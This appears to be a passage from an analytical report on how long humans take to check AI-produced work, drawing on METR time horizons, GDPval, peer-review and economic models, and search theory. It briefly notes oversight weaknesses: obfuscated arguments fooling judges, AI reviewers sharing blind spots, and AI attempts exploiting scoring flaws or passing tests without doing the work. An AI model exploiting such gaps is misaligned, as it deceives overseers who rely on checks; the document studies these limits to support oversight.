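These arguments lead to predictions about the distribution of checking times. One is about the detection curve, which plots the chance that a checker has found an existing error against the time spent looking. If Wentworth is right, the curve for some kinds of error should level off well below 100 percent, because checkers look in the wrong place or don't know what to look for. More hours from the same people would then add little.

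Checkers will probably accept some flawed work with confidence, so requesting a second check only when the first checker has doubts would miss these cases. Average checking times will probably be misleading too, because an output that nobody can reliably check either drops out of the data or counts as a quick pass.

The case that checking is not reliably cheaper would be weaker if longer checks by ordinary specialists found nearly all serious errors, including omissions, at an affordable cost. It would also be weaker if checkers were less confident when they were wrong, or if judges could reject obfuscated arguments while accepting honest ones of the same length.

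This evidence is hard to collect because errors that nobody finds don't appear in any data. Wentworth argues that a lack of known examples therefore means little. Christiano's answer is to look for flaws that took one hour to notice, then ten, then a hundred, or that only a specialist could confirm. If such flaws become rare as the hours increase, there are probably few that would take longer to find than the longest check, though this assumes that undiscovered errors resemble discovered ones. He has also asked for examples of security flaws that remain hard to recognise after someone points them out. The flaws he looked at, from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, were fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once they knew where to look.

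## The case that skilled checking hours are the limit

Leike and Wentworth disagree about how hard it is to check a piece of work, but checking can become the bottleneck even when every check is easy, because AI does the work with almost no human time. If AI wrote NeurIPS papers with no human help and people still spent 12 hours reviewing each one, as Leike estimates, the 1,000 or so hours that go into one paper today would be enough to review about 80. Quicker reviews or more reviewers would raise that limit, but a better AI writer wouldn't.

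Some software engineers say that checking already limits their work. One participant in the interview study *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) described "the bottleneck clearly moving to review", and another said that reviewing AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it. That ratio is a poor measure of reviewers' workload because it rises whenever the AI gets faster, even if reviewers do no extra work.

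### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around two costs for each task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people, so it changes slowly:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the task's outcome is clear, and S is the checker's experience. More experienced checkers can foresee more of the outcome, but they charge more. A checker with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50 percent more per check.

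In the model, automating a task pays when it costs less than human labour, and verifying the result is affordable when it costs less than the firm's budget for the check. Suppose 100 tasks divide like this:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 30 | 30 |
| Expensive to automate | 20 | 20 |

AI can do 60 of these 100 tasks cheaply, and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, here 10 percentage points, the measurability gap. This gap understates the problem in this example, because 20 of the 50 checkable tasks are ones AI can't do cheaply. Firms can therefore afford to verify only 30 of the 60 tasks that AI can do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from the other 30, in the top right corner.

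As AI gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Once AI can do all 100 tasks, people can still afford to check only 50. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI for many of the other 50, because a firm keeps the savings but other people bear part of the cost of failures.

The formula doesn't measure skilled hours very well, because t includes waiting. A venture capitalist may spend a day assessing a company and then wait seven years to learn whether the investment was good. Catalini and colleagues count the wait because the expert is responsible for the outcome throughout. That responsibility is a real burden, but hiring a second expert wouldn't shorten the wait, so tasks like this are limited by how soon evidence arrives.

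The model also compares costs one task at a time. A firm may be able to afford any single check but lack the people to do them all.

### More claims than hours

A model of peer review deals with this directly. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, define verification pressure as

Λ = R × C / B

where R is the number of claims that arrive in a period, C is the cost of checking one, and B is the checking capacity available in that period. The chance that a claim gets checked is 1 if Λ is at most 1, and 1/Λ if it is higher. C also depends on how decisive the evidence is. If a two-hour check produces evidence that is only half as decisive as it should be, it counts as four hours.

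Suppose a team has 40 checking hours a week, and its AI system writes 80 reports a week that take 30 minutes each to check. The pressure, or hours needed divided by hours available, is 1, so the team can check everything. If the AI's output doubles to 160 reports, checking them all would take 80 hours. The pressure is then 2, and each report has a 50 percent chance of being checked. If one report in ten has a serious flaw and a check always finds it, about eight flawed reports a week escape, up from none.

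The team could instead spend 15 minutes on every report, but it would then miss some flaws. A tool that made each check ten times faster without making it less reliable would let the team check up to 800 reports a week, but three more doublings would bring the AI's output to 1,280.

The 30 minutes in this example has to be the mean. Queue B also has a median of 30 minutes, but its mean is 83 minutes. At that mean, the team could check only about 29 reports in its 40 hours, and it would have fallen behind before the AI's output doubled.

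AI can increase both the number of papers that need peer review and the work of reviewing each one. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that when authors don't check their own AI-assisted analyses, the checking falls to reviewers, who can't realistically reconstruct every analysis.

You and colleagues also calculate how closely reviewers' scores would track the true quality of papers. Their formula gives a correlation of 0.89 if reviewers check half the papers and the noise in unchecked judgements is as large as the real variation in quality. However, the formula treats every score as half check and half guess. They describe a process in which half the papers get a full check and the rest get none, which would give a correlation of 0.82 (1/√1.5). Either way, a conference's scores can look informative even when half its papers go unchecked.

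Authors may respond to the lack of checking well before the scores look bad. Suppose an hour of sound research earns an author at most 1 point, while an hour of superficial polish earns 3 points if nobody checks and none otherwise. Once reviewers check two thirds of papers or fewer, polish earns at least as much as research on average (3 × 1/3 = 1). You et al. derive this from assumptions about what authors want, and nobody has measured those returns at a real conference.

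### Checking that grows with the work

AI can also produce bigger outputs instead of more of them. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang treats a task as E separate decisions and assumes that people must inspect at least a fixed fraction of them:

checking effort ≥ c × E

Reviewers may trust a better AI system more, which lowers c, but doubling the task still doubles the minimum effort. If reviewers inspect 5 percent of a 10,000-decision project, they inspect 500 decisions. With a more trusted system, they might inspect only 2 percent, but that would again be 500 decisions once projects reached 25,000 decisions.

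In Liang's simulations, total human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the task. The simulations don't test the claim about checking, because they add a fixed amount of checking effort for every decision. Liang presents the model as a framework, not a proof, and calls the proportional result "essentially bookkeeping".

The assumption that checking time grows in proportion to the work fails when a machine can do the checking. Automated tests and formal proofs can keep human checking time roughly constant as the work grows, if the tests or the formal statement capture what people want. Checkers can also run out of time when checking time grows more slowly than the work. If the team's 80 reports doubled in length and checking time grew only with the square root of length, the checks would take 57 hours a week, which is still more than 40.

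### Where future checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of skilled checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and firms are automating the junior tasks they used to learn from. "The ladder is breaking", Catalini says in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. Senior staff speed up the automation, because their corrections become training data that helps AI take over more of the work.

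In a simplified version of the model, experience settles at

S = (time spent doing the work + time spent practising) / d

where d is the rate at which experience fades. Suppose people spend 40 percent of their time doing the work and 10 percent practising, and experience fades by 10 percent a year. S settles at 5. If automation cuts the time spent doing the work to 10 percent, S eventually falls to 2, and at the same wage each check costs 2.5 times as much. But the decline is slow. After seven years S is still about 3.5, so a check costs about 40 percent more. In the team example, one doubling of AI output does more damage than that.

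Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found some evidence of the first step in payroll records. By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Most of the change came from reduced hiring. The researchers can't tell how much of this AI caused, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, so any loss of senior checkers has yet to happen.

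*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which juniors learn by working beside experts. In the model, automation can slow the spread of expertise even if junior employment stays the same, because more juniors end up working for less capable experts. The number of junior jobs may therefore not be the best thing to watch. AI can also speed up that spread if it reduces the time that supervision takes, because the best experts can then take on more juniors.

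Experiments on learning with AI are similarly mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that software engineers who learned a new code library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz. In another experiment, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In both, people who used AI to understand the material tended to do better than those who had it do the work, but participants chose how to use it.

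Employers may not notice if their staff are learning less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone.

Catalini and colleagues' equation leaves out the experience that people may gain from checking itself. Some practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say that reviewing AI-written code teaches them to spot subtle bugs. The study also warns that rushed reviews teach little, so an overloaded team that skims may become worse at reviewing. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 62 percent of developers agreed that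 their review interactions now feel less like mentoring, and 19 percent disagreed. Juniors could probably learn a lot from checking, but only if someone has time to go over the results with them.

### Faster checks and skipped checks

Human checking speed can change. You et al. suggest using AI to link each claim in a paper to its evidence, rerun the code, and test whether a result depends on a lucky random seed. Reviewers would then spend less time searching and more time judging. How much time this saves and how many errors the AI misses still need to be measured. Checking can also slow down, since developers in the *Level Up!* study reported fatigue from the heavier review load.

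Checks may also need to become more reliable over time. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse AI systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever passes a check. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 1 percent of invalid results. If 100 of every 1,000 candidates are real discoveries, it accepts about 9 false ones too. Once the easy discoveries run out and only 5 in 1,000 are real, it accepts about 10 false ones, so most of what the system keeps as new is wrong. Keeping the results trustworthy then requires a stricter check, which may use up the time that better tools saved.

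People also don't have to check everything. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that having a person read every line limits AI agents to the speed of human review, and recommends matching the checks to the risk. It cites a study of coding sessions in which only 44 percent of AI-written code survived into the saved version. If the same share of the team's 160 reports were worth keeping, checking those would take about 35 hours, which fits within 40. This assumes that deciding which reports to throw away takes no time.

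OpenAI's *harness engineering*, an account of building software with its coding agent Codex, supports both sides of the argument over whether human checking hours are the limit. As the agents produced more code, the team's "bottleneck became human QA capacity" (QA is quality assurance). The team removed that limit by moving almost all code review to AI agents, and people "may review pull requests, but aren't required to". This worked well only if the agents caught the errors that people would have caught, and AI reviewers can miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. Sampling a fraction of the outputs also saves hours, but it leaves any flaws in the rest undetected.

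### How to tell whether hours are the limit

A firm could test whether checking hours are the limit by adding AI agents in one period and skilled checkers in another. If they are, the extra agents should mostly add to the unchecked work, while the extra checkers should raise the amount of verified work almost in proportion to their hours. The pay of experienced checkers should also rise relative to that of people who do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the labour market has so far adjusted mainly through employment rather than base pay, but their data leave out bonuses and don't separate checkers from other workers.

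The strongest evidence against this view would be a firm whose AI output grew severalfold while its checking hours stayed level and careful audits found no rise in the rate of errors that checkers missed. Liang's model would be in doubt if people could check outputs ten times as large in much less than ten times the time, with the same reliability and no machine inspection.

Testing the claim about future checkers would take longer. Researchers could train one group of juniors mainly on doing the work and another mainly on checking AI outputs with feedback from an expert. After a year or two, both groups would look for planted errors in the same material. If the second group found as many errors as the first in the same time, automating junior work would not necessarily reduce the supply of checkers, though firms would still have to pay for the experts' time.

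## How long checking takes compared with doing the work

Estimating the checking fraction, T/W, requires measuring both how long people take to do a piece of work and how long they take to check it. Researchers have timed people doing hundreds of tasks because they use human working time to track AI progress. They have timed checking much less often, and seldom on the same tasks.

### Time horizons

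The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced it with 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

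METR pays skilled people to attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. An AI then attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt. From the scores METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β is how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 4, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes, the right side is zero when log₂(t) is 8, so the 50 percent time horizon is 256 minutes. The same curve gives an 80 percent chance of success at about 37 minutes.

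A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks the length of its 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

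Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

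The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

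METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting difficulty rise with human time at whatever pace best fitted the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

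Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted success better than METR's on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, by all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than those in the current set.

### Why a time horizon isn't a checking time

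None of these figures measures how long it takes to check the result. METR designed the original tasks so that a program could score them, which means checking takes almost no human time once someone has written the program. An AI with a week-long horizon might produce work that takes anywhere from ten minutes to three days to check.

METR's staff still review attempts that may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. This is partly why evaluating one AI system takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly 1,000 attempts could finish in about a day. METR doesn't say how much of the evaluation time is spent on review.

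The November update included some tasks that call for human judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and that the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI's horizon on work that a program can score may therefore be weak evidence of its horizon on work that people have to judge.

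Nguyen and Fithian's method can use any measurement attached to each task, so checking time could replace human working time. If researchers timed experts as they checked the results, they could report that an AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take, say, two hours to check. Comparing that figure across AI systems would show whether progress is concentrated in work that people can check quickly.

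### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies with average times for both doing the work and checking it. Its 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled deliverables from AI and from a professional.

Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's deliverable, so the checking fraction is about 0.27. This supports the claim that checking takes less time than doing the work, but the fraction is more than 20 times the one in Leike's estimate for NeurIPS papers.

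Patwardhan and colleagues then calculate how much time an expert would save by trying the AI first. The expert waits M minutes for a draft and spends R minutes reviewing it. If the draft isn't good enough, the expert does the whole task, which takes H minutes. With w as the share of drafts that are good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes. Graders rated its draft better than the professional's work 39 percent of the time, and the calculation uses that as w:

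4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The speedup is 404/360, or 1.12. GPT-5 writes a draft 90 times as fast as an expert does the task, but reviewing drafts and redoing the rejected ones takes up nearly all the time saved.

| Model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Drafting speed compared with an expert | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87 | 0.46 |
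| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Experts using GPT-4o would be slower than experts working alone. By the formula, trying the AI saves time only when w, the share of drafts that pass, is greater than (M + R)/H, which is 28 percent for GPT-5. Drafting takes so little time that this threshold is almost the same as the checking fraction, R/H. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, more than about a quarter of drafts must pass for the AI to save time.

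The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, and that each new GPT-5 draft has the same 39 percent chance of passing. METR's data suggest that the second assumption is too optimistic, at least for software. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases.

If GPT-5 either always passes a given task or never does, an expert who allows it a second try spends an average of 429 minutes per task, which is longer than working alone. If each try instead had an independent chance of passing, the average would be 333 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people improve their instructions after a failed draft and review the next one faster, which reduces the time.

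### The ceiling set by checking time

Even if every GPT-5 draft passed, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes waiting and reviewing. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that this limits the speedup to 3.56 times. Instant drafts would raise the limit only to about 3.7 (404/109). When people check everything, the speedup can't exceed W/T, the time to do the work divided by the time to check it.

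Models newer than GPT-5 would pass more often, but a better model only brings the speedup closer to the ceiling. Raising the ceiling requires faster checks, or enough trust to skip some. People still have reason to check current models' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six of these models on its own work in November, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, and that none met its standard for an employee.

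The 1.12 speedup is probably too low, because it assumes that an expert redoes every draft that doesn't beat the professional's work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other graders to look again at GPT-5's losing deliverables, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 percent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If experts redid 29 percent of the drafts that didn't win, the average time would be 185 minutes and the speedup would be 2.2.

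About 3 percent of the losing deliverables were classed as catastrophic, a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The formula does not include the consequences of accepting one of these deliverables.

People who check less can save more time than the ceiling allows. Lijo reanalyzes an experiment that gave consultants a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some advice on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes, and 60 percent got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more errors per 100 answers. Lijo calculates that the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo. The data don't show how much checking the consultants did, so careless checking is only one possible explanation for the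 extra errors.

Some checks take longer than doing the work. Lijo had one AI system write short financial briefs from company filings and a second system review them. The second system looked up all nine figures in each of 20 briefs and found nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing together took 3.2 times as long as having the second system write the briefs itself. The checker in this study was an AI, but a person checking figures against filings would also repeat much of the original work.

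GDPval gives only an average checking time. It could include many tasks like this, balanced by others that experts can judge at a glance.

### Grading time as a stand-in for checking time

The 109 minutes come from software that recorded how long experts spent grading a task the first time they saw it. This figure probably overstates how long checking takes. Graders ranked two or more deliverables and wrote detailed justifications, while a checker only has to decide whether one deliverable is good enough. Graders also had to read the request and any reference files, which the person who assigned the task would already know.

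But the graders didn't have to use the work or answer for its mistakes. An accountant who had to sign the spreadsheet might spend longer on it. The grades also weren't very reliable, since two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time. If each comparison has a right answer and graders make independent errors, that agreement implies each grader is right about 82 percent of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71). So 109 minutes is roughly the time needed to pick the better deliverable with 82 percent accuracy, and reaching 95 percent would take longer, if extra time helps.

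The 404-minute figure is also uncertain. Experts reported how long their own tasks took, and other experts reviewed those times. The paper separately lists an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks. With that average, the checking fraction falls to 0.19 and the ceiling rises to about 5.

Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they left out the time managers often spend checking human work. Suppose every piece of human work, including the tasks that experts redo, also needs a 109-minute review. Working without AI then takes 513 minutes and trying GPT-5 first takes 426, a speedup of 1.20.

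Some of these corrections raise the fraction and others lower it, but none brings checking time close to zero. GDPval fits a view between Leike's and Wentworth's. Checking takes less time on average than doing the work, but at this fraction an expert could check only about four times as much work as they could do in the same time.

### What maintainers accept

Researchers often use automated tests to judge whether software work is good enough. In March 2026, METR compared the results of such tests with the judgement of people who maintain the code. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who or what had written them. The pull requests were attempts to fix issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with automated tests.

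The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a rate of 34 percent would become a score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' merge rate was about 24 percentage points below their score on the automated tests, compared with about 35 points without it.

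Some rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others were badly written. The test wasn't fully realistic, because maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and the AI couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

The time horizon depended heavily on the checker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing automated tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers' approval. METR cautions that both estimates are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, but it considers the large gap between them well supported.

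An AI with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours. If GDPval's checking fraction applies, checking the AI's output on such a task takes 10.8 hours. The person then has to do the task themselves when the AI has failed, which adds an average of 20 hours. By this rough calculation, using the AI takes an average of 30.8 hours per task and saves about a quarter of the person's time.

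Suppose that a human reviewer accepts only half of the results that pass the automated tests, roughly the share in METR's study. Then only a quarter of the AI's attempts are good enough, and the average total rises to 40.8 hours. The person would finish slightly sooner without the AI. This estimate is pessimistic, since rejected work often needs only repairs, but it shows that an AI with a long time horizon can still save little or no time.

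METR's maintainers also recorded how long each review took and estimated how long they would have needed to write a proper change from scratch. Together, these times would give a direct estimate of the checking fraction, but the published results give no figures for either. The fraction would be approximate because the writing time is an estimate, though both times would come from the same person judging the same piece of work.

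### Checking during the work

People also check AI output as they go. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Developers took 19 percent longer on issues where they could use AI. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI raised total hours by 24 percent. The figure is higher mainly because times varied more when developers could use AI, and unusually long times count for more in a total than in the geometric mean behind METR's 19 percent.

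METR's screen recordings from the trial showed that developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they were allowed to use AI. If an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9 percent of that 119 is about 11 minutes, or a little over half of the extra time. But AI also reduced the time developers spent on other activities, such as writing code themselves, so this doesn't mean that checking caused half of the slowdown.

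The 9 percent is reviewing time divided by all the time spent on an issue, including work in which AI played no part, so it isn't a checking fraction either. To get T/W, we would need to know how long the developers would have taken to write the code they reviewed. The figure also combines checking with repairing.

Some checking happened after the developers submitted their work. Lijo reports that they spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes after a colleague's review when they had been allowed to use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they hadn't. Neither figure includes the colleague's reviewing time. The difference isn't statistically significant, but if it is real, AI left more problems for the colleague to find.

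### Longer tasks

As AI takes on longer tasks, it matters how checking time (T) changes with the time needed to do the work (W). If T is proportional to Wᵇ, extending GDPval's averages to a 40-hour task gives a checking time of 10.8 hours when b is 1, which keeps the checking fraction constant, and 4.4 hours when b is 0.5. For a 400-hour task, the figures are 108 hours and 14 hours.

GDPval doesn't report review times by task length, but it shows that models' win rates fall as tasks get longer, which makes b more important. If checking takes 27 percent as long as doing the work at every task length, AI saves time only when more than about 27 percent of its drafts pass. If b is 0.5, the threshold for a 40-hour task is about 11 percent.

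In OpenAI's PaperBench, a test of longer work, AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The grading covers 8,316 separate requirements, about 416 per paper. At two minutes each, an average paper would take about 14 hours to grade. Grading one attempt actually takes a human expert tens of hours, so OpenAI mostly uses an AI judge.

OpenAI also had machine-learning PhDs attempt some of the papers. After 48 hours of work, their best attempts met about 41 percent of the requirements, weighted by importance. If grading such an attempt took 20 hours, the checking fraction would be about 0.4. This may be too high for ordinary use, because a grader who scores hundreds of requirements for partial credit does more work than a checker who only accepts or rejects the result.

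Setting these figures beside the earlier ones gives a rough comparison:

| Work | Time to do it | Time to check it | Checking fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small repair to METR's code, by a maintainer | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes (average for several repairs) | 0.7 |
| GDPval task | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 0.27 |
| Attempt at a PaperBench paper | 48 hours | tens of hours | about 0.4 if grading takes 20 hours |
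| NeurIPS paper, by Leike's estimate | over 1,000 hours | 12 hours | 0.012 |

Checking takes the highest fraction of the working time for the smallest task and the lowest for the largest, as Leike's view predicts. But the checks differ too much to show a trend. NeurIPS reviewers read a paper and usually trust that its experiments happened as described, while PaperBench graders go through the code and results for each requirement. Both judge machine-learning research, yet one fraction is more than 30 times the other. The thoroughness of the check could affect the fraction more than the length of the work does.

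The fraction also depends on who does the work. The contractor who made METR's small repair took 81 minutes because the code was unfamiliar. Dividing a maintainer's 3.5-minute check by the contractor's time gives 0.04 instead of 0.7. METR warns that its task lengths are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Dividing experienced staff's checking times by those task lengths would therefore understate the fraction for a checker and worker with equal knowledge.

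Benchmarks with still longer tasks mostly avoid human checking. For *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 software projects that they estimate would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. For one project, a program compares the AI's work with an existing tool on 68,186 tests. Each check then takes little effort, but someone has to prepare the tests. Each project also has a human-written reference solution, and the team had another AI agent look for ways to pass without doing the work.

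No study has yet timed comparable checks, at the same reliability, across tasks ranging from minutes to weeks. METR's maintainer records could provide a first estimate of b, which would be the slope of a plot of review time against the time to write the change from scratch, with both on logarithmic scales. But the human-written changes in that study averaged only about 17 lines, so the estimate would be weak evidence about projects that take weeks. For those, researchers could ask experts to review finished SWE-Marathon projects by hand, some containing known errors, and record how long each expert took and which errors they found.

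## How much more a longer check finds

GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes on each deliverable, but we can't tell from that average what share of the flaws they caught, or how many more they would have caught in three hours. Estimating either requires a detection curve, and the standard one comes from wartime research on finding submarines.

### Koopman's search law

During the Second World War, the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group looked for efficient ways to detect hostile submarines. Search theory began there, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) recounts. B. O. Koopman of Columbia University later published much of the theory. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treats detection itself as uncertain, since an observer who is close enough to see a target may still miss it.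 For checking, Koopman's simplest law becomes

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here V is the time spent looking, κ (kappa) is the mean time to find an error that is there, and s(V) is the chance of finding it within time V.

The law follows from the single assumption that the chance of finding the error in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the checker has already looked. If κ is 5 minutes, or 300 seconds, that chance is about 1 in 300 each second. The chance of missing the error for 300 seconds in a row is (299/300)³⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so a five-minute check finds it 63 percent of the time. Each further five minutes has the same 63 percent chance of finding an error missed so far, so the total rises to 86 percent after ten minutes, 95 percent after 15 and 99 percent after 23.

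Real checkers can do better or worse than the exponential curve. Someone who compares every figure in a table with its source, without mistakes, is certain to find a wrong figure by the last row. Someone who gets tired or keeps rereading the same page does worse. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, De Guenin (1961) considered the exponential law fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for others, and worked out how to allocate effort under other curves.

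### The best length for a check

Lijo uses Koopman's law to calculate how long someone should spend checking an AI draft. Let q be the chance that the draft contains an error, R the minutes it takes to repair an error the checker finds, and c the minutes an escaped error costs later. Once the draft has arrived, the expected total in minutes is

V + q × s(V) × R + q × (1 − s(V)) × c

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the total. It also gives the checker another chance to catch the error, which would save c − R minutes. After V minutes, the chance that the draft has an error the checker hasn't found is q × e^(−V/κ), and the chance of finding it in the next minute is roughly that figure divided by κ. The checker should stop when the expected saving from another minute has fallen to one minute:

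q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ = 1

Solving this for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The checker should accept drafts unread when their error rate is below the threshold q†, because checking them isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, so q† is 5/590, or 0.85 percent. A draft with a 10 percent chance of an error should be checked for 5 × ln(11.8) minutes, which is about 12. Accepting such drafts unread would lose an average of 60 minutes per draft. With the 12-minute check, the average falls to about 18 minutes, including the check, the repairs and the errors that still escape.

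The same formula gives these results for other error rates:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

### Faster work with the same number of errors

An AI with a 1 percent error rate makes a tenth as many errors as one with a 10 percent rate, but just as many remain after checking. The checker stops when the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute, and that level of risk, q†, doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Drafts from the better AI start closer to q†, so the checker reaches it 11.5 minutes sooner. Final quality improves only when the AI's error rate is below q†, and the checker then doesn't check the drafts at all.

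By contrast, making errors easier to find can shorten or lengthen the best check, depending on the AI's error rate. If better tools halve κ to 2.5 minutes, q† falls to 0.42 percent. The best check of a draft with a 10 percent error rate then takes 8 minutes instead of 12, and half as many errors escape. For an AI with an error rate of 0.8 percent, which was not worth checking before, the best check would now take about a minute and a half.

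The threshold also depends on who bears the loss from escaped errors. Lijo notes that it is often someone other than the checker. If the checker bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, the checker's q† rises to 10 percent, and a draft with a 10 percent error rate gets no check. This is the incentive problem in Catalini and colleagues' model, but here it affects the length of the check.

A checker can also be wrong about how reliable the AI is. Suppose the true error rate is 10 percent and the checker believes it is 1 percent. The checker then spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3, and misses errors in 8.5 percent of drafts instead of 0.85 percent. Counting the time lost to missed errors, each draft takes about 34 minutes more than it should. If the checker instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, the loss is only about 7 minutes per draft, from unnecessary checking.

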